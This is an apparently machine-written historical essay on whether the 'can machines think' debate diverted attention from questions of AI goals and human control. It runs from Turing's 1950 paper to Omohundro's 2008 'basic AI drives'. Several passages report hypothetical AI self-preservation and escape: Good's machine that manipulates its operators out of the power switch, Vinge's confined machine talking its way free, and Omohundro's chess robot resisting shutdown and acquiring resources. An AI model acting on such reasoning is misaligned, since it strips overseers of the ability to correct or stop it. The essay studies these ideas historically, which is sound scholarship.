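# How the "can machines think" debate affected public attention to AI goals and control, 1950s to 2000s

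## Two questions about machines: can they think, and who controls them

Electronic computers became public news in the late 1940s, often called "electronic brains", and much of the argument about them since has been about whether a machine can think. Over the same decades, a few people, including the mathematicians Alan Turing, Norbert Wiener and I. J. Good, also wrote about what a capable machine would aim at and whether people could correct it or switch it off. According to the *displacement claim*, public attention to whether machines can think reduced public attention to their aims and control.

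The *thinking question* is whether a machine can think, understand or be conscious, or can pass a test that people believe shows it can. The *control question* is what aims a machine's behaviour serves, whether those aims match what people want, and whether people can correct or stop the machine.

A machine can have an *objective*, a result that people built or trained it to bring about, without wishing for anything. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Artificial Intelligence* entry gives the example of a thermostat, which keeps a room within a set temperature range by turning the furnace on and off. If someone holds dry ice next to the sensor, the furnace comes on even though the room is already warm. The thermostat is responding to the reading as its makers built it to, but the people in the room wanted something slightly different. They can fix this by removing the ice.

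Neither question settles the other, as a few familiar cases show.

| | People can correct or stop it | People cannot correct or stop it |
|---|---|---|
| **Thinks** | An employee who follows instructions and whom a manager can dismiss | A burglar whom nobody has caught |
| **Does not think** | A thermostat with a working dial | A car whose cruise control has jammed on and whose brakes have failed |

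The runaway car matters most for the history because it is a counterexample to an argument that scientists often relied on when they spoke to the public. This was the *no-will argument*, the inference that a machine without a will or mind of its own cannot escape human control or threaten people. Nobody thinks the car wants anything, yet it is dangerous. The danger soon ends because a broken car can do little and will run out of petrol, but a more capable machine might not stop on its own. The two questions are therefore related in practice, because a machine that reasons well may get round its supervisors in ways that a thermostat cannot. This depends on the machine's ability, and a person could grant it all of that ability while still denying that it is conscious.

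### Turing's 1950 paper

The question of whether machines can think had public attention before Turing wrote his famous paper on it. Edmund Berkeley's *Giant Brains: Or, Machines That Think* (1949), the first popular book on computers, defined thinking so loosely that readers could build a thinking machine at home. According to *Conjoined Twins*, a history column in *Communications of the ACM*, Berkeley's design needed two light bulbs, some relays and a pair of homemade paper-tape readers. The physicist Douglas Hartree and the neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson took the opposing view. Hartree had protested in *The Times* in 1946 against the phrase "electronic brain". In *The mind of mechanical man*, a lecture at the Royal College of Surgeons on 9 June 1949, Jefferson (1949) set out what a machine would have to do before anyone could call it the equal of a brain. *The Times* reported the lecture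 under the headline "No mind for mechanical man" and asked Turing for a reply. He said that a sonnet written by a machine would be better appreciated by another machine.

In *Can machines think?*, the historian Bernardo Gonçalves reads Turing's 1950 paper as essentially an answer to Hartree, Jefferson and the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi. Turing's friend and student Robin Gandy remembered it as "propaganda", written quickly and with giggles. So Turing took his subject from people who denied that machines could think. Where they voiced alarm, it was about the belief that machines could think, not about the machines themselves. Jefferson warned that the idea of thinking like machines suited "certain political dogmas inimical to man's happiness", and Hartree thought the fashion for decrying human reason could lead to Nazism.

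Turing (1950) opened *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* with the question "Can machines think?", but dropped it within a paragraph and replaced it with a question about a party game. Answering the original question would require defining "machine" and "think". If ordinary usage fixed the definitions, the answer would have to come from an opinion poll, which he thought absurd. Later in the paper he called the question "too meaningless to deserve discussion".

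Three people play the *imitation game*. A man (A) and a woman (B) sit apart from an interrogator (C), who knows them only as X and Y and must work out which is which. They communicate by teleprinter so that C can't hear their voices. A tries to make C choose wrongly, while B tries to help C. B can say that she is the woman, but this does little good because A can say the same. Turing then replaced A with a machine and asked whether C would be wrong as often as before. The Turing test originated in this version of the game.

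Because the contest is typed, looks and strength don't count, but the interrogator can ask about any subject. In Turing's sample questions, the interrogator asks for a sonnet on the Forth Bridge (the witness declines), sets a chess problem, and asks for the sum of 34957 and 70764. After about thirty seconds the witness answers 105621, which is 100 too low. The error is probably deliberate, because Turing explained later in the paper that a machine playing the game would include mistakes so that its accuracy would not reveal it as a machine.

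The rules of the imitation game change over the course of Turing's paper. *Turing's Test, a Beautiful Thought Experiment* (Gonçalves, 2024) counts four pairings of players A and B (man and woman, machine and woman, machine and machine, machine and man) and treats the game as a thought experiment rather than a laboratory protocol. The only machines Turing allowed in the game were digital computers. He explained that they are universal, meaning that one with enough storage and speed and the right program can mimic any machine that moves between distinct states. He therefore needed to ask only whether a single computer, suitably enlarged and programmed, could play A's part well. He predicted that in about fifty years, computers with a storage capacity of about a billion binary digits would play so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of identifying the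 players correctly after five minutes of questioning. It took longer, but language models now pass the test, as *In Defense of the Turing Test and its Legacy* (Gonçalves, 2025) notes.

### The replies to Lovelace and Jefferson

The longest section of the paper consists of replies to nine objections. One of these, *Lovelace's objection*, is that a machine originates nothing and does only what someone has told it to do. It is named after Ada Lovelace, who wrote in the 1840s that the Analytical Engine, Charles Babbage's planned mechanical computer, had "no pretensions to originate anything" and could do "whatever we know how to order it to perform". Hartree had revived the passage in a 1949 book.

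Turing began by narrowing Lovelace's claim. Her evidence gave her no reason to credit the Engine with originality, but that was far from showing that no machine could be original, and Hartree had left open the possibility of a machine that learns. Some people put the objection differently and say that a machine can never do anything really new. Turing asked who could be certain that their own original work was more than the growth of a seed a teacher had planted. Others say that a machine can never take us by surprise. Turing wrote that machines often surprised him, largely because he calculated in a hurry, and that it is a fallacy to assume that anyone who knows a fact sees all its consequences at once.

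Turing's best reply to Lovelace came at the end of his paper, in the section on learning machines. He wrote that the teacher of such a machine will often be "very largely ignorant" of what is going on inside it, which makes it strange to say that a machine can only do what we know how to order it to do. In a footnote, he pointed out that Lovelace's own sentence does not contain the word "only".

Jefferson would not agree that machine equals brain until a machine wrote a sonnet or a concerto "because of thoughts and emotions felt", and knew that it had written it. Turing answered that, on the extreme version of this view, the only way to be sure that a machine thinks is to be the machine, and the only way to know that another man thinks is to be that man. In practice, people keep to "the polite convention that everyone thinks". Turing then imagined an oral examination in which a machine defends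 its sonnet, explaining that "a spring day" would not scan in place of "a summer's day" and that nobody wants to be compared to a winter's day. He doubted that Jefferson would dismiss such answers as "an easy contrivance".

Turing's argument about evidence is strong because it shows that Jefferson was asking for more proof from machines than people ask of each other. It does not show that a machine with the right answers would feel anything, and Turing did not say that it did. He accepted that consciousness was mysterious and held only that people could answer his question without solving that mystery.

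### Aims and control in the paper

Turing wrote very little about control in the paper. He used the word only for the part of a computer that carries out instructions in the right order. He came nearest to the subject in discussing what he called the "Heads in the Sand" objection, that the consequences of machines thinking would be too dreadful, so we should hope they cannot. He attributed this objection to the wish to believe that humans are necessarily superior and so in no danger of losing their "commanding position". He declined to refute it, writing that consolation would be more appropriate and that perhaps it should be sought in the transmigration of souls. He therefore treated the possibility that people might lose command as a motive for denying that machines think, not as a problem to work on.

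The section on learning machines has more relevant material, though Turing wrote it for another purpose. He described a "child machine" in which a punishment signal makes the events just before it less likely to recur and a reward signal makes them more likely. These definitions "do not presuppose any feelings on the part of the machine". He called learning a search for behaviour that "will satisfy the teacher (or some other criterion)", and he expected machines in the near future to modify their own programs "so as to achieve some purpose more effectively". The machine he described has an objective and a teacher who cannot see inside it, and his description does not assume that it has a mind. A reader today will want to know how the teacher could tell whether the machine had learned the intended lesson or only one that earned the same rewards. Turing did not raise this question or discuss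 how anyone would stop such a machine.

Turing was aware of the question of control. His paper's bibliography lists "The Book of the Machines", three chapters of Samuel Butler's novel *Erewhon*, though the text never discusses them. Gonçalves reports that in June 1949 a Catholic priest, in a letter to *The Times*, and the *British Medical Journal*, in an editorial, had both cited the novel as a dystopia and urged scientists to stay away from Turing's research. In a 1951 talk, quoted at length in Gonçalves's *Irony with a Point* (2023), Turing cited Butler and said that one should expect machines to take control.

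The two questions had come up on the same evening, at a seminar on minds and computing machines in Manchester on 27 October 1949. Rough notes of the discussion survive as *The Mind and the Computing Machine*, by Turing and others. One of the questions for the second session was "Can you 'put a purpose into a machine'?" Turing replied that trial and error could do it. Nobody in the notes asked whose purpose it would be or whether anyone could change it afterwards. The discussion moved on to brain waves, frogs and the memory of the octopus, and later the philosopher Dorothy Emmet remarked that the vital difference seemed to be that a machine is not conscious. The organisers had called the meeting to discuss minds, so the notes are weak evidence that the question of thinking displaced the question of control.

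### Behaviour, understanding and consciousness

After 1950 the question of whether machines can think split into separate questions about behaviour, understanding and consciousness. John McCarthy and Claude Shannon, two founders of artificial intelligence, liked Turing's behavioural criterion because it involved no "metaphysical notions of consciousness", although, as Gonçalves recounts, they saw that a machine might meet it by looking up its replies in a suitable dictionary. In 1980 the philosopher John Searle raised a related objection about understanding with a thought experiment, the *Chinese Room*. A person who knows no Chinese sits in a room and follows an English rulebook to match incoming Chinese symbols to outgoing ones by their shapes. The replies seem fluent to a Chinese speaker outside, but the person understands none of them, and Searle concluded that running a program is never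 enough for understanding. On consciousness, Wolfe Mays, a member of the Manchester seminar, had argued in *Can Machines Think?* (1952) that if a machine announced "I feel toothache" we might suspect a gramophone record inside, because the words stand for a private experience that we refuse to attribute to machines. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy separates intelligence, which involves representing things, from sentience, which involves felt qualities, and reports that philosophers disagree over whether either requires the other. None of these disputes bears directly on control, because if someone connected the Chinese Room to the switches of a power station, people would need to know what the rulebook made it do whether or not anyone inside understood the symbols.

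### Three parts of the displacement claim

The displacement claim runs together three statements, and they need different evidence:

1. The thinking question dominated public discussion of computers.
2. The control question was available to the public but little discussed.
3. The dominance of the thinking question helped cause the neglect of the control question.

The usual way to test whether the thinking question dominated public attention is *content analysis*, which means sorting a defined set of texts into fixed categories so that their contents can be compared or counted. It can show what share of articles, broadcasts or book reviews dealt with thinking and what share dealt with aims or control. The count must also include coverage of other topics. If most articles about computers were about payrolls, prices and jobs, then the thinking question did not dominate, even if it came up far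 more often than control. A headline like the one in *The Times* in June 1949 shows that the question reached newspaper readers, but not that they saw it often.

The public could have taken up the question of who controls machines only if somebody had published it early enough, and where journalists and ordinary readers could find it. A popular book is therefore better evidence than a specialist journal. To show that the question was neglected, a researcher must also show that few people took it up. This part of the claim fails if nobody had posed the question, or if newspapers were full of stories about machines out of control. Stories of robot rebellions are hard to classify because they are about control, but the robot usually has a mind and resents people, so they also fit the question of whether machines can think. How a researcher classifies them could change the result.

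Causation is by far the hardest part to show. Debate about machine thinking could have been loud and debate about control quiet in the same decades without either affecting the other, and control might have seemed a remote concern simply because early computers were weak. The claim that the first debate drew attention away from the second would be stronger if some speakers raised the matter of control and then dismissed it because machines do not think, or if attention to control grew when talk of thinking died down. Experiments could also test the effect of *framing*, which means presenting a subject in a way that emphasizes some aspects and obscures others. If the claim is right, people who read an article about machine minds should afterwards show less concern about machine aims than people who read about some other aspect of computers. Evidence that the two kinds of attention rose together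 would count against the claim, because the idea of a thinking machine may be what leads people to ask who would control it. Turing's "Heads in the Sand" passage fits either view. The people he described feared for their commanding position because they could imagine a machine that thinks, and they calmed themselves by deciding that no such machine could exist.

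## Early writing on machine goals and control, 1950 to 2008

From the early 1950s, people outside computing could hear or read warnings about what capable machines might aim for and whether anyone could stop them. Turing gave one on British radio in 1951. Wiener, who taught at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, explained in two books for general readers, published in 1950 and 1964, how a machine can carry out its instructions and still do what nobody wanted. Good, who had worked with Turing on wartime codebreaking, wrote about the subject in papers between 1959 and 1982. However, some of the best arguments appeared where few people would have come across them.

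### Turing's talks of 1951

The BBC's Third Programme, a radio service for serious music and talks, broadcast Turing's *Can Digital Computers Think?* (1951) on 15 May and repeated it on 3 July. Turing mainly defended the view that it is "not altogether unreasonable" to describe digital computers as brains, but he added that if a machine can think, it might think more intelligently than people do. Even if people kept such machines subservient, "by turning off the power at strategic moments", they would feel humbled as a species. He compared this with the chance that pigs or rats might one day overtake us, which worries nobody because they have lived beside us for so long without becoming much more intelligent. He thought the danger from machines was much closer and, if it came at all, would almost certainly come within a thousand years.

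Turing mentioned the power switch only in passing and seems to have assumed that it would work. He mainly described a loss of human pride.

Turing went further in *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory* (1951), a talk disputing the claim that "you cannot make a machine to think for you". He asked his audience to assume that intelligent machines were possible and consider the consequences. The machines would not die, and they could sharpen their wits by conversing with each other, so they would soon "outstrip our feeble powers". He therefore predicted that machines would take control. But greater intelligence does not by itself give a machine a reason to take control, and Turing did not supply one. He also described a machine that would learn from "indexes of experiences", lists of the situations it had met, what it did in each and whether the outcome was good or bad. Such a machine's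 goals would largely depend on which outcomes counted as good, but he did not connect this with his prediction.

Historians disagree about how seriously Turing meant all this. Jack Copeland, who edited his papers, called the predictions "comic-strip stuff".

The audience was small for radio. *Five 1951 BBC Broadcasts on Automatic Calculating Machines* (Jones, 2004) puts the audience for a Third Programme broadcast in 1949 at about 90,000, when popular programmes on the BBC's other services drew a few million. Academics and artists were over-represented, but a survey that year classed 35 per cent of the service's audience as working class. The other talk, *Intelligent machinery, a heretical theory*, was for *The '51 Society*, a discussion programme on the more popular Home Service. Its archive entry dates it only to about 1951, and nobody knows how many people heard it.

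Jones found one review of the May broadcast, by Martin Armstrong in the BBC's weekly *The Listener*. Armstrong repeated the worry Turing had described, about where we would be if machines could think. He said he too disliked the idea, "not, however, because it frightens me", but because he thought it misused the word "think". He answered a warning about control with a point about definitions, as the displacement claim would predict. Christopher Strachey, a schoolteacher who later became a leading computer scientist, also heard the talk and wrote Turing a four-page letter, mostly about whether making a machine think would be like teaching. Two listeners are too few to generalize from, though, and the talk's title invited replies about thinking.

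### Wiener's literal-minded machines

In *The Human Use of Human Beings* (1950), Wiener presented to general readers the ideas of *Cybernetics* (1948), his technical book on control and communication in animals and machines. The first edition was openly political, and Wiener described it as a protest against the "inhuman use of human beings". His 1954 revision was more philosophical.

The revised edition quotes at length from a review of *Cybernetics* in *Le Monde* by a Dominican friar, Père Dubarle. Dubarle imagined a *machine à gouverner*, a governing machine that would collect data on markets and public opinion and work out the state's best move, as a chess program does. Wiener replied that this machine would not take control of humanity on its own, because it was "far too crude and imperfect". He thought the real danger was that a few people would use it to control everyone else. His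 first point depends on how little the machines of his day could do, so it gets weaker as machines improve, unlike the argument that machines have no will.

Wiener thought Americans had plenty of "know-how" but very little "know-what", by which he meant the ability to decide what their purposes should be. He told of a prominent engineer who bought an expensive player-piano and cared about its mechanism but not at all about the music. He feared that such people would accept a machine's decisions without asking what principles lay behind them.

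He then compared a decision-making machine that cannot learn to the charm in W. W. Jacobs's *The Monkey's Paw*. A father wishes on the paw for money and receives it as compensation for his son's death. Like the paw, the machine does exactly what its instructions specify, whatever its owner had in mind. He compared a machine that learns to the djinnee that a fisherman releases from a bottle. It decides based on what it has learned, and nothing obliges it to decide as people would have, or in a way they would accept. Checking its original instructions is therefore not enough to make it safe.

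Wiener extended the comparison to government bureaus, armies and corporations, which he called machines of flesh and blood. Even though every part of a corporation can think, the whole may give its owners a disastrous answer because they asked the wrong question, so the problem does not depend on whether the parts are conscious.

Wiener gave a fuller argument in *God and Golem, Inc.* (1964), beginning with a definition of learning that does not mention minds. Under this definition, a system that turns incoming messages into outgoing ones by some rule learns if it adjusts the rule to perform better by some criterion. Wiener's example was a draughts program by Arthur Samuel of IBM that improved with experience. A game-playing machine of this general kind can score each legal move on measures such as pieces kept and squares commanded, then play the highest-scoring move.

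The rules of draughts define winning, but in other tasks the criterion for success may leave out something people care about. Wiener imagined a machine that learns to play a war game with a conventional definition of victory. It would pursue victory by any means, even if that meant exterminating its own side, unless its programmers included survival in the definition. He compared this to magic in folk tales, which fulfils the literal request and ignores what the person meant or ought to have wished for. He suspected that the United States and the Soviet Union were both considering using learning machines to decide when to launch nuclear weapons.

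Wiener also explained why asking for the wrong thing usually does people little harm. They pursue most of their aims by feedback, comparing what has happened so far with what they expected and turning back if they don't like it. They lose the chance to turn back when designers build the feedback into a machine that nobody can inspect until it has finished. Wiener said he would hate to ride in the first trial of a car steered by photoelectric cells unless it had a handle he could use to take over. He also discussed Goethe's sorcerer's apprentice, who sets a broom to fetching water and cannot remember the words to stop it.

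The usual engineering answer was the failsafe, a device designed so that if it breaks, it breaks harmlessly. A pump that breaks should empty itself rather than explode. Wiener accepted that failsafes work against dangers people already understand, but argued that they were not enough, because a new kind of danger may go unrecognized until it is too late. He thought people had so far escaped the consequences of stating their purposes badly because their technology was weak.

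This argument is strong because it assumes little about the machine, only that its criterion differs from the wish behind it and that people cannot check its process in time. Wiener's remedy is less convincing. He wanted people to stay inside the system, as when an expert translator corrects a translating machine's drafts or a doctor completes a machine's diagnosis. That works where somebody can judge the output, but he also observed that nobody is an expert in nuclear war.

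Both books were accessible to ordinary readers. In an introduction to *The Human Use of Human Beings*, the historian Steve Heims reports that Wiener found an audience among the educated public, but that most of his scientific colleagues considered him eccentric on matters outside mathematics, especially because he refused military work. *God and Golem, Inc.* won a National Book Award in 1965, but its subtitle presented it as a comment on cybernetics and religion, and only about twenty pages discuss machines that follow instructions literally.

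### Good's ultraintelligent machine

Good wrote about much more capable machines than Wiener did. In *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (1959), he argued that once a machine is good enough, people can put it to work designing a better one, and that an "explosion" will follow in which machines take over all the problems of science and technology. He thought the result might be a utopia or the extermination of the human race, and that the important thing was to give the machines "the aim of serving human beings". This raises the questions of how to give a machine such an aim and whether the machines it designs would keep it.

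Good took up the subject again in 1962, in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, and that October he began giving the talks that grew into his best-known paper. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) defines an *ultraintelligent machine* as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so by definition an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. That does not guarantee an intelligence explosion, which also requires that each improvement not make the next one too much harder to find. Good called the ultraintelligent machine the last invention people need ever make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

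In *Some Future Social Repercussions of Computers* (1970), Good sorted computers into thirteen generations, five of which had not yet arrived, and proposed an association to deal with the dangers of the ultraintelligent machine. He argued that even if there was only a small chance of the machine coming soon, its effects would be so large that it was "not too early to entertain the possibility". He hoped that by 1980 people would have thoroughly discussed the implications and safeguards.

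In the same paper, Good explained why keeping a hand on the power switch, as some people had suggested, might not be enough to stop a machine from taking over. He wrote that the machine could recommend paying its operators well and choosing older men, who would not worry about losing their jobs. Later it could replace them with robots. If opponents of machines complained, it could have them ridiculed as "Ludditeniks", and eventually imprisoned or executed. Luke Muehlhauser (2012) reprints the passage in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, a timeline of early ideas about catastrophic risk from AI.

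For most of this story, people who trust the machine's advice give up control of the switch without anyone using force, through a series of decisions that each seem reasonable. Good concluded that people must watch the machine's "motivation" (his quotation marks), as they should watch that of politicians. The story assumes, without giving a reason, that the machine would act to avoid being switched off.

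Good then considered what would happen if machines took over and people became extinct. The society of machines might carry on in a complex and interesting way, but if machines cannot be conscious it would be "only a zombie world", with nobody to find it interesting. He gave that world a utility of zero and preferred it to societies in which a few people live in luxury while most live in misery, because he judged their utility to be negative. Good thought that machines without consciousness could still replace people, and that the lack of consciousness affected only how bad the result would be. This directly contradicts the no-will argument, and it was in print by 1970.

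In his 1982 paper *Ethical Machines*, I. J. Good asked how anyone could design a machine to behave well when philosophers had not settled the relevant questions in 2,500 years. He did not rule out building an ultraintelligent machine first and asking it for the answers. In 1959 he had recommended the reverse order, with the machine given its aim at the start. Building the machine first is risky because people would need to trust its answers before they knew how to make it trustworthy.

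Good's papers reached very different readers:

| Year | Where the paper appeared | Likely readers |
|---|---|---|
| 1959 | A printed research lecture at IBM, where Good spoke on 2 June | Computer researchers |
| 1962 | *The Scientist Speculates*, an anthology that Good edited | General readers with an interest in science |
| 1965 | *Advances in Computers*, a series of technical volumes | Computer researchers |
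| 1970 | *International Journal of Environmental Studies*, first volume | Academics in several fields |
| 1982 | *Machine Intelligence*, a series of research volumes | AI researchers |

Even a specialist who opened the 1965 volume could easily have missed the point about control. Going by the contents list of his paper, Good spent four pages on ultraintelligent machines and their value, and twenty on a theory of how groups of brain cells work together. The power-switch argument, the one most useful to a newspaper reader, appeared in a new academic journal on environmental studies.

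### From Moravec to Omohundro

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, agreed in *Mind Children* (1988) that intelligent machines threaten human existence. He argued that even machines only as clever as people would have enormous advantages in any competition. He still wanted to build them, because he believed that a deadly virus, an asteroid or the expanding sun would sooner or later destroy a culture that stopped growing. Moravec thought of the machines as humanity's descendants, so he was less troubled than Wiener or Good about losing control to them.

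In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), a paper for a NASA symposium, the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge quoted Good's 1965 argument and predicted superhuman intelligence within thirty years. He doubted that people could keep such a machine locked up. If you were confined to your house, he wrote, and your only contact was with masters who thought a million times more slowly than you, over some years you could surely come up with "helpful advice" that would incidentally set you free. As in Good's story, the people let the machine out themselves. Vinge's version relies on a difference in speed, so it applies even if the masters are careful.

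Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, reached many more people with *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us*, an essay in the April 2000 issue of *Wired*. He traced his alarm to a conversation in a hotel bar in 1998. The inventor Ray Kurzweil said that people would become robots or merge with them, and John Searle, the philosopher behind the Chinese Room argument, replied that this could not happen because robots could not be conscious. Joy had thought of sentient robots as science fiction, but Kurzweil partly persuaded him that they were near.

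Joy's main argument, though, was that robots, engineered organisms and molecule-sized machines could all copy themselves, so one mistake or one malicious person could do unlimited damage. People might be able to make them with knowledge alone, without the rare materials or large factories that nuclear weapons require. He also quoted a passage by the terrorist Theodore Kaczynski in which people come to depend so heavily on machines that switching them off would amount to suicide. Joy proposed giving up certain lines of research.

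Much of the response concerned that remedy. John Seely Brown and Paul Duguid, who studied technology and organisations, answered that Joy had projected the technology forward and left out how society shapes and restrains it. On 1 April 2000, Joy, Kurzweil and Moravec took part in a debate at Stanford University titled *Will Spiritual Robots Replace Humanity by 2100?*, which combined the nature of the robots and the danger from them in one question.

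A year later Eliezer Yudkowsky published *Creating Friendly AI* (2001) online through the Singularity Institute, a non-profit founded in 2000, thirty years after Good had asked for an association. Yudkowsky agreed with sceptics that a machine would not resent its makers or long for freedom, because those are human emotions and nobody would have put them in. But he argued that it could still do great harm if its goals were wrong. He proposed designing the machine to treat its programmers' account of its goals as evidence that might contain mistakes about what those goals should be. A machine built this way would have reason to welcome corrections, because it would learn more about its goals from them.

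In a chapter of the Oxford University Press book *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), Yudkowsky retold a story, possibly untrue, about a neural network that learned to pick out photographs of camouflaged tanks. It did well on the test pictures but failed in use. The photographs with tanks had been taken on cloudy days and those without on sunny days, and the network had learned to recognize the weather. Turing's account of the child machine had left open whether a teacher can tell what the pupil has learned, and the story illustrates why correct answers alone may not be enough to tell.

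The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave Wiener's point about literal-mindedness its best-known modern form in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003). In his example, a superintelligence whose top goal is making paperclips would turn first the Earth and then parts of space into paperclip factories. It would not correct the goal later, because changing it would lead to fewer paperclips. Bostrom also drew the more hopeful conclusion that a machine that starts with a friendly goal should protect that goal for the same reason. This offers an answer to the doubt about whether Good's machines would keep the aim of serving people, but it also means that the makers must get the goal right at the beginning.

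In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), a paper for a conference on artificial general intelligence, the computer scientist Steve Omohundro gave the reason missing from Good's account of the power switch. He described a robot whose only goal is to win at chess. Unless its designers take special care, he argued, it will resist being turned off because it can't win games while it is off. It will also try to acquire resources and copy itself, since both help it to play more chess. Omohundro called these tendencies "drives", by which he meant that they would appear in almost any goal-seeking system unless someone designed against them. The argument applies to machines that plan ahead and can represent how being shut down would affect their goal, but not to programs that only score the next move on the board, such as the early draughts programs.

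### Consciousness in the arguments about control

Interest in machine minds led Turing and Joy to the problem of control. Turing's broadcast warning begins with the condition that a machine can think, and Joy became alarmed when he started to take sentient robots seriously. Their cases count against a simple version of the claim that debate about machine thinking displaced attention to control. But a warning that begins with machine thinking is easy to dismiss for anyone who is sure, as Armstrong was, that machines cannot think.

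Wiener's and Good's arguments about control did not depend on whether machines could think. Wiener's argument required only a machine that improves by some criterion. Good defined ultraintelligence by what a machine could do, and treated consciousness as a separate matter that affected the value of a world without people. Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, in a 1998 paper, explicitly left open whether it would be conscious, and Yudkowsky and Omohundro also reasoned from goals and abilities. Readers could find such an argument in a popular book by 1964 at the latest. If the public neglected it, the reason cannot be that every warning about control came with a claim about machine minds.

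Vinge falls between the two groups. He wrote of computers that might be "awake", but his argument about confinement needs only a machine that is fast and has the goal of getting out. He also remarked that most of the controversy about AI had been over whether anyone could create the equal of a human mind in a machine. Because he had no stake in the displacement claim, his remark is useful evidence that the thinking question dominated debate in the field, though it is weak evidence about newspaper coverage.

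### Muehlhauser's timeline as evidence

Much of what people now know about this early literature comes from Muehlhauser's timeline, which runs from Samuel Butler in 1863 to Vinge in 1993. The timeline makes it easy to show that an idea existed by a certain date, and it recovers texts that few readers would otherwise find. In one of these, from 1966, Cade argued that governments would face a dilemma over intelligent machines. A machine would make poor decisions if a government restricted its information, but giving it unrestricted information would in effect hand it the country. Cade expected governments to do so anyway, for fear of domination by a rival that already had.

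The timeline is much weaker evidence about public attention. Muehlhauser compiled it in 2012, knowing which ideas had come to matter to people who worry about AI, and he labelled older texts with later terms. For instance, he described a 1947 story about over-protective robots as an example of "perverse instantiation", Bostrom's term for when a machine meets its goal as literally stated but defeats the goal's purpose. Readers in 1947 may have understood the story quite differently. A list made this way can also make people seem part of a continuous tradition when many of them had not read each other.

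Muehlhauser said that the list was incomplete and that he had selected for significant new ideas. That rule suits a history of ideas but not a measure of attention, which consists largely of repetition. When a commenter proposed adding the film *The Terminator* (1984), Muehlhauser asked what new idea it had contributed. The commenter conceded that there was probably none, but said the film had brought old ideas to a broader public. Another commenter complained that the list was cherry-picked because it left out the sceptics. Muehlhauser asked for examples of criticism from before 1993 and got none, which may mean that there were few critics or that few people had noticed the ideas.

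The gaps between entries also don't show that the public was silent. The timeline has no entries between 1951 and 1959, when Wiener's revised book was on sale and the BBC regularly broadcast programmes about computers and cybernetics. It includes no sales figures, print runs or audience estimates for any entry. It also omits Wiener, although his two books probably reached more general readers than all of Good's papers combined.

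## What computer scientists told the public, 1946 to 1970

In February 1946, the US Army announced ENIAC, which it described as the first all-electronic general-purpose computer. From the beginning, the people responsible for such computers told the public that the machines could not think. They were mostly correcting exaggerated publicity, and what they said was largely true of the computers of the time. But when Wiener warned in a leading scientific journal in 1960 that machines might do great harm by pursuing the wrong purpose, a well-known computer scientist replied that machines have no will.

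### Denials by the builders

In its press release, the War Department (1946) called ENIAC a "mathematical robot" but explained that it did not "replace original human thinking". It freed scientists from long calculations, and a mathematician, physicist or engineer still had to analyse each problem and set up the sequence of operations. This was a fair description of the thirty-ton machine, which the Army had ordered to compute firing and bombing tables. ENIAC's first problem took two weeks, but only two hours of that was electronic calculation. People spent the rest reviewing the results and the details of operation, so they had many chances to notice a mistake.

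Newspapers still called ENIAC a "wonder brain," and its builders repeated the caution. Martin's (1995) study of the publicity, *ENIAC*, quotes a *Baltimore Sun* article in which John Mauchly, one of the two inventors, "took pains to make clear" that the machine did not replace original thinking. The rest of that sentence matches the press release almost word for word, so the article and the press release are not independent evidence of what the builders believed.

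That October, a school pupil wrote to Mauchly about doing an algebra problem on a computer. Mauchly answered that a calculating machine doesn't know how to do algebra, only arithmetic, and that somebody must first decide which arithmetic it should carry out. He concluded that bigger and faster machines made it more necessary for the country to train students in mathematics. He was telling the pupil that people would still have work to do. He didn't discuss what a machine might do wrong, but the pupil's question about algebra gave him no reason to.

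In Britain, *The Times* ran an article headlined "An Electronic Brain" on 1 November 1946. Hartree immediately wrote to complain, and the newspaper printed his letter on 7 November under the headline "The 'Electronic Brain': A Misleading Term; No Substitute for Thought". He wrote that computers "can only do precisely what they are instructed to do" by their operators (quoted in Gonçalves). In his 1949 book, he explained that a layman would take "electronic brain" to mean that the equipment could think for itself, when the designer and the operator had to do all the thinking beforehand. He held that this was true even of instructions that involved "judgment".

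Hartree's letter was about the word "brain", but the phrase "electronic brain" had reached the public along with a remark about scientists' responsibility. On 4 November, *An "Electronic Brain"* (1946), in the New Zealand newspaper the *Press*, reported a speech in which Admiral Mountbatten described the new machines as part of a "revolution of the mind". He said that scientists now faced "formidable and serious" responsibilities, and criticized them for sitting in ivory towers and washing their hands of the results of their inventions.

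In a *Daily Telegraph* interview published the same day as his letter, Hartree also said that the implications were so vast that "we cannot conceive how they will affect our civilisation". In *Lady Lovelace's Objection*, Gonçalves takes him to have meant the practical uses of scientific computing, including energy and warfare. Hartree's point about instructions does not rule out harm in either field, because a machine that did precisely what its operators instructed could cause enormous damage if they had instructed it badly.

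Turing replied in February 1947, in a lecture to the London Mathematical Society that Gonçalves quotes. He agreed that a machine that does something other than what it was instructed to do has made a mistake. But he said people had so far treated computers as slaves, giving them only jobs planned in such detail that the user "fully understands what in principle is going on all the time". He asked whether this always had to be so, and proposed a machine that could alter its own instructions and learn from experience. If Turing was right, Hartree's description applied only to the way people were then using computers. The user's full understanding also did much to keep the machines under control, and Turing was proposing to give some of it up. He presented this as a step towards intelligence, not as a risk.

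Martin counts Turing among the builders who tried to calm the publicity, because a 1946 newspaper article credited him with the remark about Nazism that Hartree had made in the *Telegraph* interview. But Turing, one of the most important builders, thought that machines would eventually think, so the builders were less united than her account suggests.

Another computer specialist, Paul Armer of the RAND Corporation, a research institute in California, later admitted that he had joined in publicly denying that computers could think. By then he was defending research on machine intelligence in *Attitudes Toward Intelligent Machines* (1960). His admission suggests that some of the people who made these denials were reacting to talk of "giant brains" more than stating a settled view.

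Manufacturers had a commercial reason to say the same thing. Penn State's *Attack of the Giant Brains* describes the research of Charles Yood, a historian who found boxes of cartoons, magazine articles and press releases from the 1950s and 1960s in IBM's archives. In one cartoon, a boss shouts at an employee that the company doesn't pay him to think, because it has an electronic brain for that. Office workers worried that computers would take their jobs, and the business-machine industry responded with a public relations campaign that included testimony to Congress.

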